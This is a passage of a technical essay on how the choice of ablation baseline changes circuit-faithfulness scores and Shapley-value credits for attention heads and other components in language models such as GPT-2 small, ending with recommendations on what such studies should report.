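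The difference had already affected a comparison of circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced one of these methods in 2023, had tested three of them on X-Proportion by comparing their results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling instead, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

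The same mismatch partly explains why counterfactual inputs did better than means in the MIB benchmark, which tests every circuit with counterfactual replacements.

### The faithfulness of a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the result with the intact model. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used the percentage of the logit difference that remained:

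$$\text{faithfulness} = 100\% \times \frac{v(C)}{v(N)}$$

A faithfulness score is one value of the characteristic function divided by the intact model's score. The circuit scored 87%, with a logit difference of about 3.1 compared with the intact model's 3.56.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several other ways, and some scores were above 100% while others were below 0%. A score above 100% means that adding the remaining components to the circuit lowers the logit difference, and a score below 0% means that the circuit alone gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

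The baseline caused only part of this range. The original test replaced whole head outputs with means, and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues varied three choices:

- They ablated connections instead of whole outputs, which gave much higher scores. With the circuit's specific token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- They ablated at every token position instead of only those that the circuit specifies, which consistently lowered the scores.
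- They took replacements from individual prompts with three unrelated names instead of averaging over such prompts. This also lowered the scores, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs.

Only the last step changes the baseline alone. Miller and colleagues call it resample ablation, although the replacement prompts come from a set built for the task. Switching from outputs to connections changes the players, and changing the positions affects which parts of a head the coalition keeps. The full range, from below 0% to above 100%, therefore shows how much v(C) can depend on the whole set-up and overstates the effect of the baseline alone.

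The original test averaged over about seven examples per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. This fits the lower scores for individual prompts, because a mean over one prompt is that prompt's activation, and a mean over a few prompts lies between a single replacement and the true mean. Two studies that both use mean ablation can therefore get different values for the same coalition if they average over different numbers of prompts.

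The score also depended on how the percentage was calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the intact model's. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The first method gives 2/2.05, or 98%. The second gives the average of 75% and 1,000%, which is 538%. Prompts on which the intact model's logit difference is close to zero dominate the second average.

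Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention the right answer first. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit does much better or worse than the full model on individual prompts.

Other circuits were also sensitive to the choice of ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak found a circuit in a four-layer model that fills in the names of a Python function's arguments in its documentation. They tested it by replacing whole outputs with activations from other prompts. Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, and the circuit gave many more correct answers when they used mean activations than when they used activations from other prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak's trust in the circuit might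 therefore have depended on which replacement they used.

The baseline can change the total that Shapley values divide among components. In one task, Pythia 2.8B had to say whether a named person plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component was replaced by its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as with random guessing. When every component's value came from a prompt about a player of another sport, the model was never right, because the replacement always supplied a wrong answer.

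The empty coalition is therefore worth about 1/3 with means and 0 with counterfactual activations. For a model that answers every prompt correctly, the credits would add up to about 2/3 with means and 1 with counterfactual activations. The published circuit also scored 0% with counterfactual activations, far below its score with means. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original finding, which concerned where the model recalls the sport and was not presented as a complete circuit.

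How close a circuit comes to the best available can also depend on the ablation baseline. Li and Janson compared a hand-made circuit for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small with circuits found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 42% less loss than the hand-made one. Under the other baselines, searches found smaller circuits with 70–84% less loss.

### Comparing sets of heads

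In a small experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, Park and colleagues found that a difference between two sets of heads disappeared under mean ablation. One set appeared in the model's circuits only after the reasoning training, and the other came from its circuits before that training.

On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the intact model scored 66.2%. Zeroing the new heads lowered this to 59.0%, and zeroing the older heads lowered it to 53.0%. In a pilot, mean-ablating five heads of either kind lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%, so the ranking became a rough tie but did not reverse.

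The comparison is rough. The zero-ablation tests removed five to ten heads and started from a higher score. The model sampled its answers at random, so a difference of a few points could be partly noise. The average was also a doubtful reference because the prompts varied so much.

Their most dramatic result came from zeroing heads in a circuit for general-knowledge questions, after which the same model scored zero on all four reasoning benchmarks. In a 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing such heads barely changed two of the scores and raised the other two. Scoring zero on four different tests looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one skill. No mean-ablation version of this result has been published, but one could help show whether later layers needed the heads' information or only their usual output.

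By contrast, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions whether they replaced activations with zeros or means. They studied six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five language models with 2–4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

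The circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their tasks. With the more consistent of two scoring methods, the task's circuit contained a median of 89% of the components selected for each example. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With the other scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons had little consistency across examples but much more task-specific effects. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions held.

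This stability applies to broad conclusions about sets of components, and many individual components could have changed rank without affecting them. The consistency result was also unlikely to change, because Li and Subramani used zero and mean ablation only to test the finished circuits. Both scoring methods had already selected the components by comparing each prompt with a counterfactual one.

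The two scoring methods disagreed more than any two baselines in Li and Janson's table. Their component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36, although both methods used the same activation differences. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that a fast approximation to an ablation effect can reorder components at least as much as a change of baseline can.

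### What separates stable cases from unstable ones

Constant information explains the clearest change, the one in X-Proportion, and probably also the low rank correlation for zero ablation on IOI. In a network where contributions simply add up, with w as the read-out, hᵢ as component i's output and μᵢ as its average, the gap between two components is

$$\text{zero: } w \cdot (h_i - h_j), \qquad \text{mean: } w \cdot (h_i - h_j) - w \cdot (\mu_i - \mu_j)$$

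A component i that ranks above j under zero ablation will rank below it under mean ablation if i's advantage in average output is larger than its total advantage on the prompt. Switching from zero ablation to another baseline should therefore change rankings most among components with large average outputs. Mean ablation and resampling both preserve those averages, which may be why their rankings agree about equally well with the counterfactual ranking.

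Rankings are also more stable when the gaps between scores are large. In factual recall, the first MLP layer's score is several times the runner-up's, so it stays first even when the scores change a lot. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the components in second and third place changed even with the same kind of replacement. Sampling noise alone can therefore reorder components with similar scores.

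Comparing sets of components can also cancel some of the disruption that a baseline causes. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. If zero ablation disrupts both sets equally, the disruption cancels out in the difference in accuracy. A Shapley value has no such control, because it includes any drop in performance that the component's baseline causes.

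For Shapley values, the most important difference between these studies is the number of missing components. Guo and colleagues' stable ranking comes from networks with one layer replaced at one position. Li and Subramani's circuits also leave most of the network intact. Each example selects 10% of the components, and a component must appear in half of the examples, so a circuit can contain at most 20% of them. In contrast, Miller and colleagues found large changes when testing the 26-head IOI circuit, a test that ablates most of the model's 144 attention heads.

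Coalitions with no more than 20% of the components missing have only about a fifth of the weight in a Shapley value. The stable results therefore cover the part of the average where the baseline has the least influence. They give good reason to trust a large leave-one-out effect that persists under several baselines, but much less reason to expect Shapley values to agree across baselines.

A direct test would be feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. One could draw a thousand random orders of its 156 components and run each order with both baselines, for about 312,000 runs per prompt. Using the same orders for both baselines would remove some of the sampling noise from the comparison and show at which coalition sizes the two rankings begin to diverge.

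## What makes a baseline defensible

Researchers who agree that the baseline changes the credits still disagree about how to choose it. Li and Janson argue that a single baseline is right for measuring importance. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the task, and Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer activations from a chosen prompt. Another option is to train the network so that a zero means a component is absent.

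### One baseline for importance

Li and Janson derive optimal ablation by asking how well a particular model could have done, at best, without a component. Everything except the component's value must stay fixed, because the question is about that one model. The model also has to do without the component, so the replacement value must be independent of the prompt, which they call *total ablation*.

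The word "best" then implies using optimal ablation, because its fitted constant does the least damage of any total ablation. On this argument, the other total ablations overstate importance, because any extra damage they do is spoofing.

The argument is strong when a single component is missing but weaker for Shapley values, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. Li and Janson also concede that they have no fully precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show which measure is correct. Someone who plans to delete a head, for example, wants to know what happens without a helpful constant in its place.

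An ablated network can have a low average loss and still behave differently from the original. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) replaced everything outside a circuit with jointly fitted constants and checked whether the circuit reproduced the full model's errors as well as its correct answers. The constants helped some circuits for completing Python documentation, but large gaps between the circuits and the full model remained on indirect object identification (IOI). These gaps may be due to the circuits rather than the constants, since no constant can restore a missing mechanism.

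### The task comes first

Miller and colleagues hold that a task is defined by a set of prompts together with a choice of ablation. In their X-Proportion example, one connection carries only the positions of the letters. That connection belongs in the circuit if working out positions is part of the task, and the prompts alone don't determine whether it is.

Someone still has to decide whether the constant may vary by position, even if, as Li and Janson could reply, the task enters through the prompts and the loss, and one constant is best once these are fixed. A separate constant for each position would preserve the position information in X-Proportion. Li and Janson share one constant across positions, which would destroy that information and so amounts to treating position as something to remove.

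The debate about input features supports Miller and colleagues. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of framing an attribution problem, because it fixes the difference to be divided. For components, this difference is v(N) − v(∅), so the choice of baseline determines what is being explained.

But this position gives no grounds for calling any baseline bad. If every ablation defines its own task, a circuit that fails when its inputs are full of noise has merely failed a different task. Li and Janson's argument helps supply such grounds. The question should determine which information to remove, and among replacements that remove the same information, the one that does the least damage is best.

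### Choosing a contrast

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying activations from another prompt in most situations, because the researcher can then change one feature and hold the rest constant. In IOI prompts, the researcher can change the names, swap their roles or positions, or remove the repetition, and each change traces a different property. They suggest small changes for exploring what a component does, and prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly computes for confirming a finished circuit.

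Shapley values are linear, so averaging over several kinds of prompt pair averages the answers to several questions. Reporting each kind separately is more informative.

Li and Janson object that such prompt pairs take ingenuity to construct and that the replacement still depends on the prompt. The second objection matters if the goal is to remove all the information a component carries, but much less if the goal is to explain the difference between two prompts, because the information they share should then stay.

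### Training the network to accept zeros

Dropout sets randomly chosen components to zero at each training step, so later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing component rather than as a signal. In such a network, zero ablation should measure only the loss of information.

Li and Janson object that retraining produces a different network, so the result may not explain the original one. They also object that dropout rewards the network for working with parts missing, which encourages it to spread the same computation over many components. This makes the network harder to divide into parts with distinct roles, even though the measurements become more accurate.

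Ghorbani and Zou provide some evidence from a second copy of their gender classifier, SqueezeNet, which they trained while dropping each filter with a probability of 0.5. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% without dropout. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and removing its most valuable filters reduced its accuracy less. It also tolerated the removal of almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable. But removing the 30 most valuable of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance, so dropout had not spread the computation evenly.

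The experiment supports the second objection but doesn't test the main benefit. Ghorbani and Zou define removal as fixing a filter's output at its mean, whereas dropout trains a network to work when some activations are set to zero.

A fixed dropout rate also prepares the network for only a narrow range of coalitions. If each of 2,976 filters drops out independently with a probability of 0.5, the number remaining is nearly always between 47% and 53% of the total. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every size. Drawing a new rate between 0 and 1 for each training example would match this, because for a network with n components

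$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

for every number k of missing components. Such training would probably lower accuracy further, since the network would often have to work with almost nothing.

A newer approach keeps the network fixed and trains the decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into parts and learns how important each part is on each input. A part with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, but setting a part with an importance of 0 to any strength from off to fully on should barely change the model's output. Training checks this with random strengths and with strengths an optimiser has chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

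This is a stricter requirement than that the network still work when all the unimportant parts are removed at once, and it avoids the objection about retraining. However, it only makes the unimportant parts safe to remove. Computing a Shapley value also involves removing important parts, and that still requires choosing a baseline.

### Information in the replacement

These arguments suggest several tests to run before trusting a set of Shapley values. The simplest is to check that the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. Zeros, overall means, fitted constants and random donors pass this test, but counterfactual inputs fail.

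Some other baselines fail less obviously. Matched donors depend on how difficult the prompt is for the model, and a mean calculated separately for each sentence template leaks information about the template. Such a leak is harmless if the question isn't about the leaked information. For instance, leaking the template doesn't matter when studying how a model chooses between two names, because the template doesn't determine which name is right.

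### The meaning of the empty coalition

The credits divide v(N) − v(∅), so we should be able to say in words what v(∅) represents. For input features, the decision-threshold baseline of Izzo and colleagues meets this requirement. When they removed features one by one, it was the only baseline that steadily reduced the magnitude of the model's log-odds to zero on both data sets.

On IOI, any baseline that is independent of the prompt similarly gives a logit difference v(∅) that averages exactly zero, provided each name is right as often as it is wrong in otherwise identical prompts. When every component is at its baseline, the final stream at the last token contains no information about the names. The logit of "John" is therefore the same whether "John" is right or wrong, and the logit differences cancel across prompts. This holds for zero, mean and optimal ablation, and for resampling when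 one averages over donors. On a single prompt, v(∅) may still reflect the network's general preference for one of the names.

The baselines differ more when the metric is KL divergence from the full model. Zero ablation leaves whatever prediction the last token's embedding happens to produce. Fitted constants can give v(∅) a clear meaning. If q_x is the full model's prediction on prompt x, the best single prediction for all prompts is the average q̄, and its expected divergence is

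$$\min_p\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D(q_x\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_x\,D(q_x\,\|\,\bar q)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the prompt and the predicted next token. If the constants can produce q̄, the Shapley values divide this mutual information among the components. This interpretation requires constants fitted for the fully ablated network, because constants fitted one component at a time may not give an output close to q̄.

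Under counterfactual-input ablation and joint resampling, v(∅) is usually just a score on other prompts.

### Rewriting the network

Credits that describe what a network computes shouldn't change when someone rewrites the weights without changing the function. Sundararajan and Najmi include a similar axiom for input features, which requires that a temperature receive the same credit in Celsius and in Fahrenheit if the baseline is converted too.

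Suppose we rewrite a network so that a component outputs ch + d instead of h, for some scale c and constant d, and later layers undo the change. The credits stay the same if the baseline r becomes cr + d. Every standard baseline changes this way when recomputed, except zero, which stays at zero and so fails whenever d isn't zero. This problem arises in practice when we fold an attention head's value bias into the layer bias.

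The test needs little extra work. A researcher can load GPT-2 small with and without TransformerLens's default processing and compare v(S) for a few hundred coalitions. Apart from rounding, any difference comes from how the weights are stored. The test doesn't apply to credits used for pruning, where the stored constants matter.

No baseline keeps Shapley values unchanged when a network is rewritten to move input-dependent computation from one component to another. The rewriting changes what the components do, so different values are appropriate.

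### Heavily ablated networks

Ablating components should remove the information they carried without disrupting the network in other ways. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, checked this before choosing how much to ablate. They zeroed random sets of components in image classifiers and measured accuracy and the correlation between outputs before and after ablation. Zeroing 15% of components caused a significant drop in accuracy in convolutional networks but not in a vision transformer. They chose to ablate 5% or 10%, because a network with too many components missing may no longer represent the original.

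A baseline for Shapley values has to be defensible even when many components are missing, since only about a tenth of a Shapley value's weight falls on coalitions with at most 10% of components missing. In language models, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found small circuits by replacing the excluded connections with activations from corrupted prompts, then tested those circuits using mean activations instead. On the Python documentation task, two of the circuits scored 0.00 and another scored 0.92. Circuits that still worked after the change of replacement generally kept most of the network.

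Heavy ablation also has an advantage, because it exposes components whose loss others would normally compensate for. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored heads by ablating many at once, varying the share from 12.5% to 87.5%. When more than half of the heads were ablated, the scores identified smaller sets of heads that explained the behavior equally well, and the results were consistent across these high shares. This consistency is an argument against simply avoiding small coalitions, although it doesn't show that the ablated networks behaved normally.

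A network without the relevant information should do badly, so low performance alone doesn't count against a baseline. A more useful test is to compare baselines that remove the same information at the same coalition sizes. If one causes a much larger loss than another, the excess is spoofing. Optimal ablation has done best by this standard, although nearly all of the evidence comes from single components and circuits.

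### Predicting new ablations

If the scores summarise how the network responds to ablation, they should predict the result of ablating a new set of components. Shah and colleagues built their method, COAR, around this test. COAR ablates many random sets of components and fits one score per component by linear regression. The predicted output is a constant plus the scores of the components that remain. They compared these predictions with the measured outputs for new random sets of ablated components.

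With 5% of the components ablated in an ImageNet classifier, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out effects. In a smaller network, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the new sets contained 10% of the components, the same share used for fitting, and 0.68 when they contained 15%.

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression, but with different weights. They are the scores whose sums best match v(S), subject to being exactly right for the empty and the full coalition. All coalitions of size s together get a weight proportional to

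$$\frac{1}{s(n-s)}$$

With 156 components, coalitions of one component get about 39 times as much total weight as coalitions of 78. Shapley values may predict light ablations less well than COAR does simply because they also have to fit coalitions with almost every component missing.

A poor prediction doesn't prove that the baseline is bad, because interactions between components can also cause errors. If the network works only when two components are both present, each gets a credit of 1/2. The prediction for either one alone is then 1/2, but the true value is 0.

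Accurate predictions don't prove that the baseline is right. When a model's output is the sum of two heads and a bias, zero-ablation credits predict the output of every coalition exactly, but moving a constant from the heads into the bias can reverse the heads' ranking. As Shah and colleagues point out, ablation doesn't remove a component, and their scores predict the effect of the particular change they make to it.

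A stronger version of the test uses scores from one baseline to predict ablations with another. Shah and colleagues fitted scores to networks in which they had halved the activations of the chosen components. Those scores also predicted the effect of setting the components to zero.

### A second baseline

Repeating an analysis with another baseline can reveal findings that depend on the choice of baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided inputs into bands and extracted a circuit from each. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small advantage on the band they came from, and it was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. Under zero ablation, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the effect came from the resampled activations rather than from specialisation.

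Two baselines can give different results without either being wrong, because they can measure different effects. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components flips a decision, but ablating any one of them doesn't. For example, suppose two components each add 2 to a score on the original prompt and −3 on another, and the decision is "yes" when the score is above zero. Zeroing one component leaves a score of 2, so the answer stays "yes", but patching one with its value from the other prompt gives −1, which changes the answer to "no".

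The leave-one-out effects on the decision are therefore 0 with zeros and 1 with patching. Each component's Shapley value is 1/2 under both baselines, because either component is enough with zeros and both are necessary with patching. Averaging over coalitions removes the disagreement between baselines here, but it can also create one in other cases.

The second baseline should therefore remove the same information as the first. The mean activation over IOI prompts and the activation from a randomly chosen IOI prompt are a suitable pair, since both preserve what all the prompts share.

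### Where the tests conflict

The table shows how the baselines do on the tests that depend mainly on the replacement.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Optimal | Resample | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear meaning for v(∅) under any metric | No | No | If fitted for the empty coalition | With joint donors | Yes, if the last tokens match |
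| Unchanged when a constant moves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little extra damage in large ablations | Often fails in transformers | Varies | Best so far | Often fails | Better for close pairs |

Removing all information about the prompt conflicts with keeping the network in a normal state. At the extreme, replacing each activation with itself keeps the network normal but removes nothing. Halving activations is a milder case. In Shah and colleagues' small network, the outputs stayed highly correlated with the originals even with 30% of components halved, and the scores predicted the effects of new ablations well. But this baseline fails the independence test because a halved activation still carries all the information in the original.

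Scores predict best when the ablated networks stay close to the intact one, but if coalitions are restricted to large ones, the scores no longer satisfy the efficiency axiom. Similarly, the fitted constants that give v(∅) its clear meaning may not suit coalitions with only a few components missing.

Some tests matter more than others. A baseline that fails the rewriting test can't support any claim about what the network computes. Dependence on the prompt is a problem only if it preserves information that the question is about. Baselines pass the damage and prediction tests to varying degrees, so these tests are better for choosing between baselines that have already passed the others.

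### Two questions about IOI

One can ask which heads make GPT-2 small output a name at all, or which heads determine which of the two names it outputs. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for the first question and mean ablation for the second. Matching the baseline to the question is right, but zero ablation removes too much. The two questions also need different metrics, because the logit difference cancels out the effect of heads that raise both names' logits equally.

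Suppose a *name score* measures how strongly the model favors names over other words, and three heads affect it:

- Head P adds 3 to the name score on every IOI prompt and nothing on text where no name is due.
- Head Q copies the right name, which adds 1 to the name score and 2 to the logit difference. It can affect the logit difference only if P's output is present.
- Head R adds 2 to the name score on every kind of text.

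Averaged over IOI prompts, Q's output still promotes names but favors neither of the two.

| Baseline | Name-score credits of P, Q, R | Logit-difference credits of P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean over text where no name is due | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |

When the question is which heads make the model produce a name, the mean over other text gives the most useful answer. The IOI mean gives every head zero credit because it preserves the behavior under study, and zero ablation credits both P and R, although R does nothing special on IOI. When the question is which heads determine the choice between names, the IOI mean credits only Q. The other baselines give P half the credit because it creates a context in which Q can work, even though P has no influence on which name the model favors.

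In GPT-2 small, a suitable metric for the first question is the log-odds that the next word is a name. The baseline could be a mean over text in which the next word is of another kind. Another possible baseline is the activations from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary wanted the apple to", where the next word should be a verb such as "be". This prompt differs from the original by only one word, and both end in "to", so the empty coalition gives the prediction for the second prompt.

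For the second question, the metric is the logit difference and the baseline is a mean over many IOI prompts, in which each name is the correct answer as often as the incorrect one. Randomly chosen IOI donor prompts can serve as the second baseline. In the heavy-ablation test, partly ablated networks should still rank names above other words, because the baseline is meant to hold that context fixed. If they don't, some of the credit for choosing a name belongs to heads that maintain the context.

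### What to report

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any test of a circuit:

- the size of the components
- whether to ablate whole outputs, single connections or longer paths
- the replacement value
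- the token positions
- whether the replacement destroys or restores the original signal
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made the same choices. They treat the metric as a further choice.

A Shapley study has to state more, because it runs many different ablated networks. For the two IOI questions, the main entries would be:

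| | Producing a name | Choosing between names |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 144 heads, with MLP layers always running | The same |
| Metric | Log-odds that the next word is a name | Logit difference, with each name's logit reported separately |
| Baseline | Mean over text where no name is due | Mean over IOI prompts with balanced names |
| Total to divide | Log-odds on IOI minus log-odds with all heads at baseline | Logit difference minus its value with all heads at baseline |
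| Second baseline | Activations from the "wanted" prompt | Random IOI donors |
| A credit of zero could mean | The head writes the same on IOI as on other text | The head treats all IOI prompts alike |

The report should also give the measured v(N) and v(∅), the number of prompts used to compute each mean, any exempt token positions, and whether the software moved biases before the analysis. For resampling, it should specify whether missing components share a donor. It should also include the number of sampled orders, the uncertainty of each credit, and any rule for skipping coalitions.

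*Circuit Condensation* is a good model for wording the result. It names its ablation method, uses the same one for every circuit it compares, and explains that its circuit sizes don't imply a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero. A Shapley study of the second IOI question could likewise say that a head contributes a certain amount to choosing the right name, relative to its average output on IOI prompts. It shouldn't say that the head is responsible for that share of the model's ability to complete the sentence, because the baseline leaves much of that ability in place.
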